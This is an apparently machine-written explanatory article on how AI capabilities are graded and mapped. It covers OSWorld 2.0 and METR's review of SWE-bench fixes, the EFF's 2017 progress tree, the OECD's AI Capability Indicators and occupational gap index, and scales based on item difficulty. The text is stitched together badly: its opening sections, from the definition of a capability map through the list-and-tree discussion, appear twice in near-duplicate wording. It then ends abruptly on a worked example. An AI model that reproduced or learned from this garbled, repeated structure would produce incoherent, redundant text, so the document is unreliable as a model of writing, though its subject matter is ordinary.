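# Mapping which AI capabilities are near-solved, approaching solution or still exceptionally hard

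## What a map of AI capabilities is

A capability map lists tasks or abilities and grades AI systems' progress on each as of a stated date. Its purpose is to distinguish what AI systems can do now, what they may do soon, and what nobody has yet got them to do. The grades may be words such as "solved" and "not solved", comparisons with people, or numbers on a scale. Encyclopedia editors, a digital-rights group and an intergovernmental organisation have each worked on such a map.

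Most of the difficulty in mapping AI capabilities lies in deciding what level of performance earns each grade. For office work on a computer, for example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives AI systems 108 long jobs on a desktop machine. In one job, an expense claim, the system has to follow a tutorial, pull the right amount out of messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank site, react to a new email that changes the task, ask the user about an inconsistency, and submit the form. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best system on the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the jobs. It scored 54.8% under partial credit, which awards points for each checkpoint reached (a job has about 27 on average).

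Both numbers are correct. Someone who needs the claim filed will care about the first, since a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Someone who wants to know which parts of the work a system can handle will learn more from the second. The same model also scored 83.5% on the previous generation of the test, where a typical job takes a person about two minutes. If a map had a single entry called "using a computer", any of these three numbers would be accurate there.

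Software repair has a similar problem. The test SWE-bench Verified gives a system a real bug report from an open-source project, and automated checks decide whether the system's fix works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the automated checks. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

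The five models in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its figures are old by now. METR also does not treat the result as a ceiling on ability, because the systems had only one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer. But passing the checks and being accepted are still different criteria, and anyone making a map has to choose between them.

### Tasks, capabilities and tests

A task is a specific job with a checkable result, such as filing an expense claim. A capability is a general ability, such as using a computer, that people infer from success on many tasks. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark's problems as a sample from a much larger set that could have represented the same ability. The sample can be skewed, and the definition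 of the ability can also be vague. Among the reviewed articles that defined what they were testing, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute.

Readers can infer more from METR's best-known chart than its data support. The chart plots the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that readers may take this for a chart of ability in software development, when it shows the time horizon on METR's own set of tasks. The two differ if human working time stops predicting which tasks are hard for AI systems. This happened when METR repeated its analysis on video-understanding tasks and found only a low correlation between human time and AI success.

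Benchmark labels are also a weak guide. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings correlated about as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. The labels may be poor, or models that are good at one of these things may at present tend to be good at the rest. Either way, a test with "reasoning" in its name does not justify a separate entry for reasoning on a map.

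A score also needs a point of comparison. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test, and it can be lower than one would guess. METR mixed 47 human-written fixes into its review, all of which the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The average gap between the automated score and the maintainers' verdict is about 35 percentage points without this adjustment and about 24 with it. Nearly a third of the apparent shortfall came from reviewers being inconsistent, or at least stricter than their predecessors.

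A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and retries. A language model cannot click on anything by itself. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of computer-operating models, the harness prepares the applications, uploads the input files, passes screenshots to the model, carries out the clicks and keystrokes that the model outputs, keeps notes on progress through a long job, and saves the result for checking. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. The research group Epoch AI notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so some of the difference between scores from before and after that date may come from the harness rather than the model.

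### A list and a tree

The simplest maps are lists. One that volunteers maintain in an online encyclopedia sorts AI results into five classes:

- optimal: no better performance is possible
- super-human: better than all humans
- high-human: better than most humans
- par-human: similar to most humans
- sub-human: worse than most humans

This list is easy to read at a glance. An entry names the task, its class and often a year. Connect Four, for example, reached "optimal" in 1988. But the scheme mixes two standards. "Optimal" compares a system with the best possible play, which exists for Connect Four but not for writing a letter. The other four classes compare it with people, and "most humans" is a strange comparison for specialist work. Most humans cannot program, so a system that writes any working code beats most of them, but an employer would want to know how it compares with programmers.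 The list also has no place for the test, harness or success rate behind a class, and some of its entries are years out of date.

*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), a project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, arranges the field as a tree. Problems such as vision or translation between languages are at the top and branch into subproblems. For example, vision contains image classification, which contains pedestrian detection. A problem or subproblem can have metrics, which are usually test datasets. A metric's measurements each record one program's score on one date. The project marks every metric "solved", "not solved" or "?".

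The measurements are the best thing about the tree. Under ImageNet, a contest in recognising what is in a photograph, it shows the winning error rate falling from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017, with a source beside each figure, so a reader who doubts the "solved" mark can check the evidence. The five-class list gives no comparable evidence.

Eckersley and Nasser counted 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements in the tree, with 62 of the metrics solved. That share is a poor measure of how much of AI was solved, because 46 of the 62 are games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. Each game counts as a separate metric, and researchers had a large ready-made stock of them. Of the 58 problems, 34 had no metric at all. Eckersley and Nasser tagged 11 problems as relevant to safety, and those had five metrics between them, all for pedestrian detection. They tagged one problem, the detection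 of security bugs in code, as a potentially "unsafe" development, and it had no metrics.

I would not hold the blanks against the project, since an honest blank tells researchers where to build a test.

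## What a map of AI capabilities is

A capability map is a list of tasks or abilities, each graded by how far AI systems had got with it by a stated date. Some maps use words for the grades ("solved", "not solved"), some compare AI systems with people, and some use a numerical scale. Encyclopedia editors, a digital-rights group and an intergovernmental organisation have all worked on such maps. Their purpose is to separate what AI systems can do now from what they may do soon and what nobody has yet got them to do.

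Most of the difficulty is in deciding what earns a grade. For office work on a computer, for example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives AI systems 108 long jobs on a desktop machine. In one job, an expense claim, the system has to follow a tutorial, pull the right amount out of messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank site, react to a new email that changes the task, ask the user about an inconsistency, and submit the form. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best system on the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the jobs. The same system scored 54.8% under partial credit, which awards points for each checkpoint in a job (about 27 on average).

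Both numbers are right. Someone who needs the claim filed will care about the first, since a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. The second is a better guide to how much of the work a system can handle. The same model also scored 83.5% on the previous generation of the test, where a typical job takes a person about two minutes. A map with a single entry for "using a computer" could accurately show any of these three numbers.

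Software repair has a similar problem. The test SWE-bench Verified gives a system real bug reports from open-source projects and uses automated checks to decide whether its fixes work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, asked whether the projects would want these fixes. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes (submitted as pull requests, or PRs) without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Even after METR allowed for the reviewers' inconsistency, about half of the changes that passed the automated checks would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

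The five models in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so its figures are old. METR also doesn't treat the result as a ceiling on ability, because the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer. But passing the checks and getting accepted are still different criteria, and anyone making a map has to choose between them.

### Tasks, capabilities and tests

A task is a specific job with a checkable result, such as filing an expense claim. A capability is a general ability, such as using a computer, which people infer from success on many tasks. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, treats the problems in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that could have represented the same ability. The sample can be skewed, and the ability itself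 can be vague. Among the reviewed articles that defined what they were testing, 47.8% used a definition that is open to dispute.

A well-known chart by METR plots the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that readers may take this for a chart of ability in software development, when it shows the time horizon on METR's own set of tasks. Ability and time horizon diverge if the time people need stops predicting which tasks are hard for AI systems. When METR tried the analysis on video-understanding tasks, for example, human time and AI success had only a low correlation.

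Benchmark labels are a weak guide too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings correlated about as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", as between benchmarks with the same label. If the labels named separate abilities and the benchmarks measured them, the correlations should be stronger within a label. The labels may be poor, or models that are good at one of these things may currently tend to be good at the rest. Either way, a test with "reasoning" in its name does not justify a separate entry for reasoning on a map.

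A score also needs a point of comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test. This baseline can be lower than one would guess. METR's review included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them when they reviewed them again. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment reduces the average gap between the automated score and the maintainers' verdict from about 35 percentage points to about 24.

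A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and retries. A language model cannot click on anything by itself. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of computer-operating models, explains that the harness prepares the applications, uploads the input files, passes screenshots to the model, carries out the model's clicks and keystrokes, tracks progress through a long job, and saves the result for checking. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. If a score from after that date is higher than one from before it, the increase may reflect a better harness as well as a better model.

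### A list and a tree

The simplest maps are lists. One that volunteers maintain in an online encyclopedia sorts AI results into five classes:

- optimal: no better performance is possible
- super-human: better than all humans
- high-human: better than most humans
- par-human: similar to most humans
- sub-human: worse than most humans

This scheme is easy to read at a glance. An entry names the task, its class and often a year. Connect Four, for example, has been "optimal" since 1988. But the scheme uses two different standards. "Optimal" compares a system with the best possible play, which exists for Connect Four but not for writing a letter. The other four classes compare it with people, and "most humans" is a strange comparison group for specialist work. Most humans cannot program, so a system that writes any working code beats most of them, but an employer would want to know how well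 it does against programmers. The scheme also doesn't record the test, harness or success rate behind a class, and some of the list's entries are years out of date.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, made a more structured map. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) arranges the field as a tree, with problems such as vision or translation at the top. Problems branch into subproblems, so vision contains image classification, which contains pedestrian detection. A problem or subproblem can have metrics, each usually a test dataset, and each metric has a list of measurements. A measurement is one program's score on one date. Each metric is marked "solved", "not solved" or with a question mark.

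The measurements are the best thing about the tree. The entry for ImageNet, a contest in recognising what is in a photograph, tracks the winning error rate from 28.2% in 2010 down to 2.3% in 2017 and gives a source for each figure, so a reader who doubts the "solved" mark can check the evidence for it.

The totals are a poor measure of how much of AI is solved, because they depend on which benchmarks researchers had available. By Eckersley and Nasser's own count, the tree held 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements, and 62 of the metrics were solved. But 46 of those 62 are games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. Researchers had a large ready-made stock of these games, and each counts as a separate metric. Meanwhile, 34 of the 58 problems had no metric. Eckersley and Nasser tagged 11 problems as relevant to safety, and those had five metrics between them, all for pedestrian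 detection. They tagged one problem, the detection of security bugs in code, as a potentially "unsafe" development, and it had no metric.

The blanks are arguably a strength of the project, since they show researchers where to build a test. Other omissions are easier to miss. Eckersley and Nasser explain in *AI metrics*, the project's code repository, that they did not track the speed or efficiency of training. The tree also didn't show what any one system could do, because a different program could hold the record on each metric. They listed "solve all the other solved problems with a single system" as a separate challenge, with a question mark against it.

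They did compare problems with human ability, though more loosely than the five-class list does, and they called human performance a "very arbitrary standard", but a familiar one. One tag marks problems that most capable people can solve, another marks those that only the very best people or whole organisations can solve, and a third marks those that no person or organisation can solve.

### The AI effect

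A list of what machines cannot yet do is biased by the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Chess is the usual example. People had long treated strong chess as a mark of intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics replied that the machine had used brute force and understood nothing. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text are also now regarded as ordinary engineering.

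The critics may have had a point. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win was evidence that chess needs less general ability than people had assumed, and some philosophers defend reclassification on similar grounds. But if a map drops tasks once they are solved, it lists only unsolved ones, and a reader who compares versions from two different years can't see any progress. A map should therefore grade each task without judging whether it requires intelligence, and keep the solved entries with their dates. The EFF tree did this, listing computer chess and Go as solved a few lines above translation, which was not.

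A map can add harder tests without moving the goalposts, as long as it keeps the easier ones as separate entries. When XLANG Lab moved from two-minute desktop jobs to 1.6-hour workflows, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 83.5% to 20.6%. A map that covers both needs one grade for short desktop jobs and another for long workflows.

### Who reads a map

Forecasters want to know how fast a grade is changing and when it will change next, so they need results from the same test, scored the same way, at several dates. The choice of criterion also affects their forecasts. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance of AI-written fixes was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. The evidence weakens further if one counts only the leading models, but if the finding holds, forecasters who extrapolate the automated score will expect useful systems too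 early. METR advises forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

Employers and educators instead need to know which parts of a job a system can do as well as a trained person, and so which skills are still worth hiring for or teaching. A trend line doesn't help them much without a measure of how well people in the relevant occupation perform. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published work on how to compare tested AI capabilities with human skills. Its own scales rest on expert judgement.

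Lawmakers and safety teams ask which capabilities need rules or safeguards, and how soon. EFF built its tree to learn which types of AI called for legal, political and technical safety work, preferably before the problems arrived, according to its launch post. For these readers, even a low success rate can be alarming. A 20% success rate can justify "not ready" on an employer's map, because an office cannot hand its expense claims to a system that fails four times in five. The same rate can justify "act now" on a security team's map, because an attacker may be able to retry. If each attempt on a network has a 20% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower.

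### How to make one

Making a map starts with choosing its units and its scale. Units can be very small or very large. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* tests separately whether a model can find the right button on a screenshot and whether it can finish a whole job. Existing tests favour small units. The OECD notes that many areas of AI began with problems too big to solve, which researchers then had to break into smaller ones, and that nobody has evaluated every task AI now automates. It is better to choose units that fit the reader's question, and leave a blank where no test exists, than to let the available tests determine the map, as the available Atari games did in 2017.

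In its launch post, the EFF asked which problems were well solved, which were close to it and which remained "exceptionally hard". With somewhat tighter definitions, these categories make a usable scale. A task is near-solved when systems meet nearly all the stated criteria for "solved" on a sound test and someone can name the remaining gap. It is approaching solution when systems fall short but are improving at a measured rate that would get them there within a stated time. It is still exceptionally hard when systems score low on a sound test without steady improvement, or when no sound test exists. Because this last grade covers both measured failure and lack of knowledge, a careful map marks which one applies.

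The mapmaker next defines "solved" for each task by specifying what result counts as success, how often a system must achieve it, and which people it has to match. The mapmaker should write this definition down before looking at the scores, because afterwards it is very easy to pick a number that makes a system look good or bad.

Then somebody has to check the evidence. A chapter from the OECD offers good questions to ask about any test. Do its problems represent the ability fairly, or only a biased part of it? Is it a toy, a game, a realistic simulation or real life? Does it report an absolute score, or one relative to something such as human performance? Tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI, for example, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

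The mapmaker assigns grades only after that, and records the date, criterion, system and harness for each. For example, a score of 20.6% on long computer jobs in June 2026, counting only fully completed jobs, rules out "near-solved". Choosing between "approaching solution" and "still exceptionally hard" requires at least a second score on the same jobs under the same rule, because a single score does not show how fast results are improving.

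Finally, the grades need review, which works better if the mapmaker has said in advance what would count as being wrong. In early 2017, the researcher Brundage published specific, falsifiable forecasts, which he later checked against what had happened. He kept them short-term so that he would get feedback in a reasonable time. The EFF tree, by contrast, has not been updated since 2017, according to a notice on its archived page.

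## Grading capabilities by expert judgement

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators grade AI on nine broad human abilities. Experts estimate the grade where test results are missing, whereas the EFF tree left a blank wherever researchers had no test for a problem. The OECD released the indicators on 3 June 2025 as a beta, a draft open to comment.

The intended readers are governments. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators, notes that OpenAI's o1 scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and asks whether that makes AI ready for use across the economy. Hardly anyone could answer from the score alone. The OECD already runs PISA, an international survey of what 15-year-olds can do, and the team hopes its indicators will lead to something similar for AI.

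### How the OECD built the scales

Economists often study AI's effects on work one task at a time. The OECD team built its scales around abilities instead, because a modern economy has thousands of distinct tasks, most of which require several abilities at once. Human abilities also change little over time, so a scale that ends at full human ability should outlast any single benchmark. The nine scales cover mental abilities such as language and problem solving, and physical ones such as handling objects. The OECD drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the beta.

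Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieval by Google Search. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Levels 2 to 4 are ordered by difficulty for AI, and they differ in kind as well as in degree. On the Vision scale, for instance, a level 3 system copes with modest changes in lighting and in an object's appearance, while a level 4 system copes with large changes and also uses feedback on its performance to improve.

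A core group of 30 specialists, mostly from computer science, psychology and educational assessment, worked on the scales with the OECD's staff over five years. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the result, some judging the whole framework and others only the scales in their own field.

The experts rated AI on each scale at the highest level where it performs reliably. They drew on benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems, and judged whether each test was relevant and what its scores meant. The evidence was very uneven. Researchers have been building benchmarks for language and vision for decades, but social interaction and creativity have no formal assessments. Within a scale, the middle levels often have standard tests but the upper levels may have none, so the experts estimated performance at those levels. A 3 for Vision is therefore based on more measurement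 than a 3 for Creativity.

To be rated at a given level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the ability described there. The experts knew of a few vision systems with some level 4 abilities, but they kept the rating at 3 because none was reliable enough. Elsewhere the OECD words the rule more strictly, saying that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although any one system may lack some. The difference matters for borderline cases such as Language. Neither wording sets a success rate, so two careful experts could disagree about whether a system that succeeds nine times in ten is reliable.

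### The nine ratings

The experts rated AI at level 3 on four scales and level 2 on the other five. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024. The table also names the kind of system behind each rating and summarises the OECD's reasons.

| Scale | Rating (of 5) | Systems behind the rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Broad knowledge and many languages, but weak analytical reasoning |
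| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and similar models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO | Models have good social memory but little social perception; robots have basic perception but weak problem solving |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules | Superhuman at narrow jobs such as logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Efficient and surprising strategies |
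| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents built on them | Some monitoring of their own understanding, but trouble with unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Generalise from stored knowledge, but do not learn step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Cope with modest variation only |
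| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Cannot yet work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

These ratings are almost two years old and are best read as a record of late 2024. The experts considered an early preview of o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They left its successor o3, DeepSeek R1 and the agents that companies released in 2025 to the next edition.

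### Two ratings up close

On the Language scale, the experts placed models such as GPT-4o on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. Level 3 requires a reliable grasp of meaning, the ability to process text, speech and images, support for diverse languages, some capacity to adapt through repeated training, and advanced logical and social reasoning. The models could not produce well-formed analytical reasoning or learn dynamically, and they tended to hallucinate, presenting false information as true. The experts still gave them a 3 because the models' strengths covered most of the level's description.

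That decision follows from the "most aspects" rule and seems fair, but the table doesn't show how close it was. Language models only just reached level 3, while the best vision systems were at level 3 with some level 4 abilities, and both are listed as a 3. A half-level or a short note beside the number would have kept this information.

The experts based the Creativity rating on AlphaZero, a program Google introduced in 2017 that learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. They judged that its strategies met level 3, which requires valuable outputs that differ greatly from a system's training data and challenge traditional boundaries. They rated typical language models at level 2 because, in their view, models that learn from human writing and work by probability cannot produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge, although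 their outputs are often useful and occasionally new.

Both halves of this judgement can be challenged. The level 3 description also mentions combining ideas across domains, which a board-game program does not obviously do. Perhaps the experts accepted it because a system needs only most of the aspects. The argument about language models is based on how they work, not on a test of what they produce, so a model that did make something substantially new would be treated as an exception or go unnoticed. An expert panel could instead judge outputs without knowing their source, as METR's maintainers did with code.

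The choice of AlphaZero also makes the rating easy to misread. A summary on the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* page lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, yet Creativity is rated 3, the highest rating given on any scale. The summary does fit language models, which are what most readers have in mind.

### Problems with the method

Each rating in the indicators reflects the best system of any kind, and no single system had the whole profile in the table. Symbolic programs earned the 2 for Problem solving, while the OECD team put language models at level 1 on that scale in late 2024 because they hallucinated and were brittle. The profile of a typical language model of that date would be lower than the published one on two scales, with a 1 for Problem solving and a 2 for Creativity. Systems can also share a level without sharing abilities,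 as GPT-4o and AIBO do on the Social interaction scale.

The OECD replies that the scales "reflect the general state of the art, not specific system limitations". That is a reasonable aim for a government that wants to know what at least one AI system can do, but a poor basis for deciding what a particular product can do. The OECD also suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Nine separate specialist systems could together meet that benchmark, but the collection would not count as a general intelligence. The benchmark works only if a single system must reach level 5 on every scale.

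Another weakness is that the ratings were bound to fall near the middle. The experts described the levels using the major steps in each field, with those already achieved at the bottom and those remaining at the top. The OECD acknowledges that ratings of only 2 and 3 are "an indirect consequence of our approach". A 3 out of 5 does not mean that AI has covered 60% of the distance to human ability. The steps on different scales also have no common size, so a 3 for Vision and a 2 for Manipulation do not show that vision is closer to completion. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which the OECD says it wants to make more consistent.

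The OECD says the scales are meant to communicate the main developments in each field, from the past to a hypothetical future in which AI can do everything people can. It expects many researchers to disagree with the ratings or with how it spread capabilities over the levels, and it invites them to send corrections. Scales that researchers compute from the difficulty of test items depend less on where experts set the levels, but even a scale with arbitrary steps can show change as long as the steps stay the same. If a later edition moved Manipulation from 2 to 3 under the same description, that would indicate progress. But one edition cannot show a trend, so readers can't yet use the indicators to identify which abilities are approaching solution.

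Scales written by different experts can place related abilities at different levels. Systems stop hallucinating at level 5 on the Knowledge, learning and memory scale, and critical thinking also arrives at level 5 on the Language scale. But on the Metacognition and critical thinking scale, systems can critically evaluate knowledge at level 3. If a developer built a model that could reliably tell what it knew from what it didn't, that advance might move AI from level 2 to level 3 on Metacognition. On the other two scales, it would count towards level 5, which AI couldn't reach until it had also met the requirements of level 4.

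According to the OECD, the mismatch reflects the experts' different views about how hard hallucination is to solve, and a future version may need to align the scales. The OECD adds that the scales remind the public that hallucination is one challenge among many. The experts did not agree on whether hallucination would be among the next problems to be solved or among the last, and readers can't see this disagreement from the nine numbers alone.

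### The promised update

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026, with regular updates to follow. For each update, staff would check new results on the benchmarks behind the scales, search the literature for new tests, and ask the OECD's network of researchers to vet the conclusions. The OECD also planned to start a monthly survey of experts in 2026 on abilities that public benchmarks miss. In 2027, it would work on new tests for the levels that lack good ones.

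The update does not seem to have appeared on time, and there was still no sign of it in September. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe dated 8 September, describes the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, promotes one new product, which applies the indicators to occupations. As of June, the newest publication there was dated 26 May 2026, the day that product came out. The OECD may have revised individual ratings without announcing a new edition, but the public evidence suggests that the November 2024 set is still current.

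Expert panels take a long time to convene, which is a serious problem when mapping a fast-moving field. The beta's ratings were already about seven months old when it came out, and the experts had to leave models released in those months for the next edition.

### From ratings to occupations

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a new working paper, uses an AI Capability Gap index to estimate how close AI is to meeting the requirements of different occupations. A low value means that AI already has, or nearly has, the levels of ability an occupation requires. The OECD intends the measure to help governments think about the next 5 to 10 years.

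The OECD had outlined the method in 2025. People who know an occupation would judge what level it needs on each of the nine scales. Statistical methods and AI would extend a sample of these judgements to the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. The final step would be to compare the required levels with AI's ratings. As an example, the OECD tentatively judged that adapting lessons to the needs of different students, one part of a teacher's job, takes level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's ratings on those three scales are 3, 2 and 2, so it falls short by two, three and two levels.

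The index figures below for the main groups of occupations come from news coverage of the finished paper in Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026).

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
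| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

Wealth Professional reports that billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers score at or near zero. Judges, psychiatrists, firefighters and chief executives are among those with the largest gaps. Some occupations are mainly exposed to AI systems that handle language and reasoning, and others to robots and machine vision.

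A gap of zero means that for every ability the job needs, some AI system has reached the required level. It does not mean that any one system has all of them, because the best system of any kind sets each rating. A bookkeeper uses language, memory and problem solving on the same set of accounts, whereas the AI profile's problem-solving rating comes from logistics software. This may not matter much for clerical work, since a single language model could plausibly cover most of the job, but the index alone doesn't show whether it can.

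The results also depend heavily on close calls in the ratings. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* refers to a "total gap index", which suggests that the index adds up the shortfalls on the nine scales. If it does, office work is less than one level short in total. If the experts had rated language models just below the threshold for level 3 instead of just above it, the gap would have grown by a full level for every occupation that needs level 3 language, and an office job with a gap of 0.8 would have gone to 1.8.

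The age of the ratings matters for the same reason. The paper's abstract doesn't date the "current" capabilities it uses, but they are most likely the November 2024 ratings, since no newer ones seem to have been available in May 2026. According to Wealth Professional, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, exposure would extend to computing and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. So if AI has gained even one level since late 2024, the published index understates exposure for a large group of professionals. The index doesn't show whether this has happened, but updated ratings could.

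Other measures of AI exposure rank occupations quite differently from the gap index. Karamanli cites earlier OECD work that found high-skilled workers to be the most exposed. The Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) describes a brief from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), which found that recent methods tend to show high exposure in management, finance and computing. In the gap index, management is among the least exposed groups. The rankings probably differ because the methods measure different things. A method that counts the tasks AI can help with will give a lawyer a high score, because much legal work is reading and drafting. The gap index measures whether AI has every ability a job needs, at the required level, and a lawyer's job also takes judgement and dealing with people. AI could therefore change many of a lawyer's tasks without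 being able to do the whole job.

None of these measures forecasts job losses, as the OECD says of its own index. The ILO brief recommends treating exposure figures as early warnings and combining them with data on employment, wages and the use of AI at work. AI's ability to do work can differ widely from its actual use. Il Foglio applied the OECD's approach to Italian office occupations and estimated that about 1.8 million workers are exposed in theory, but only 16.4% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI at all in 2025.

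## Grading capabilities by measured task difficulty

The OECD's experts wrote the levels of each scale and judged which level AI had reached. In a newer method, experts only write the scales, by describing what makes a test item easy or hard, and a system's answers determine its level. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues built scales of this kind for language models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and tested whether the scales predict success on new questions.

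The basic quantity is the demand level, a rating of how much of a given ability a test item requires, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven of the 18 scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to the everyday facts that most people in a society learn. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked as one question have more volume than a single sum and are harder to get right, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

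The researchers also recorded how hard each item is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.

### From answers to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 text questions from 20 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question on each scale using the scale's written description, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. It's less clear that outsiders would interpret the scales the same way.

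The next step is to run a model on the questions and calculate the share it gets right at each level of each scale. A question counts towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand on that scale. A question that needs level 3 logic and level 5 chemistry is a poor test of logic, since a model that fails it may have failed because of the chemistry.

A logistic curve with two parameters then summarises the results:

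P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

Here P is the chance of success, d is the item's demand level, s is the steepness of the curve, and a is the system's ability. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and P is one half. A system with an ability of 4 therefore gets about half of the level 4 items right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. Its plain score on the nearly 3,800 items behind that figure was 62%. If the test had contained each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, the plain score would have dropped below 40%. The ability would have stayed at 4.3, because the curve uses the success rate at each difficulty level, regardless of how many items are there. Ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. With most statistical methods for extracting abilities from test results,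 the scale shifts whenever new models are added.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that these are ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice the demand of level 2, which is harder to accept. They explain that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). But on the curve above, the log-odds are s × (a − d), which fall by the same amount with every level, so it is safer to treat the levels as ordered steps.

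### One item worked through

In one invented question, a vaccine fridge at 5°C loses power at 2 a.m. and warms by 1.5°C an hour. The vaccine is useless after six hours above 8°C. When does it become useless? The fridge reaches 8°C at 4 a.m., so the answer is 10 a.m.

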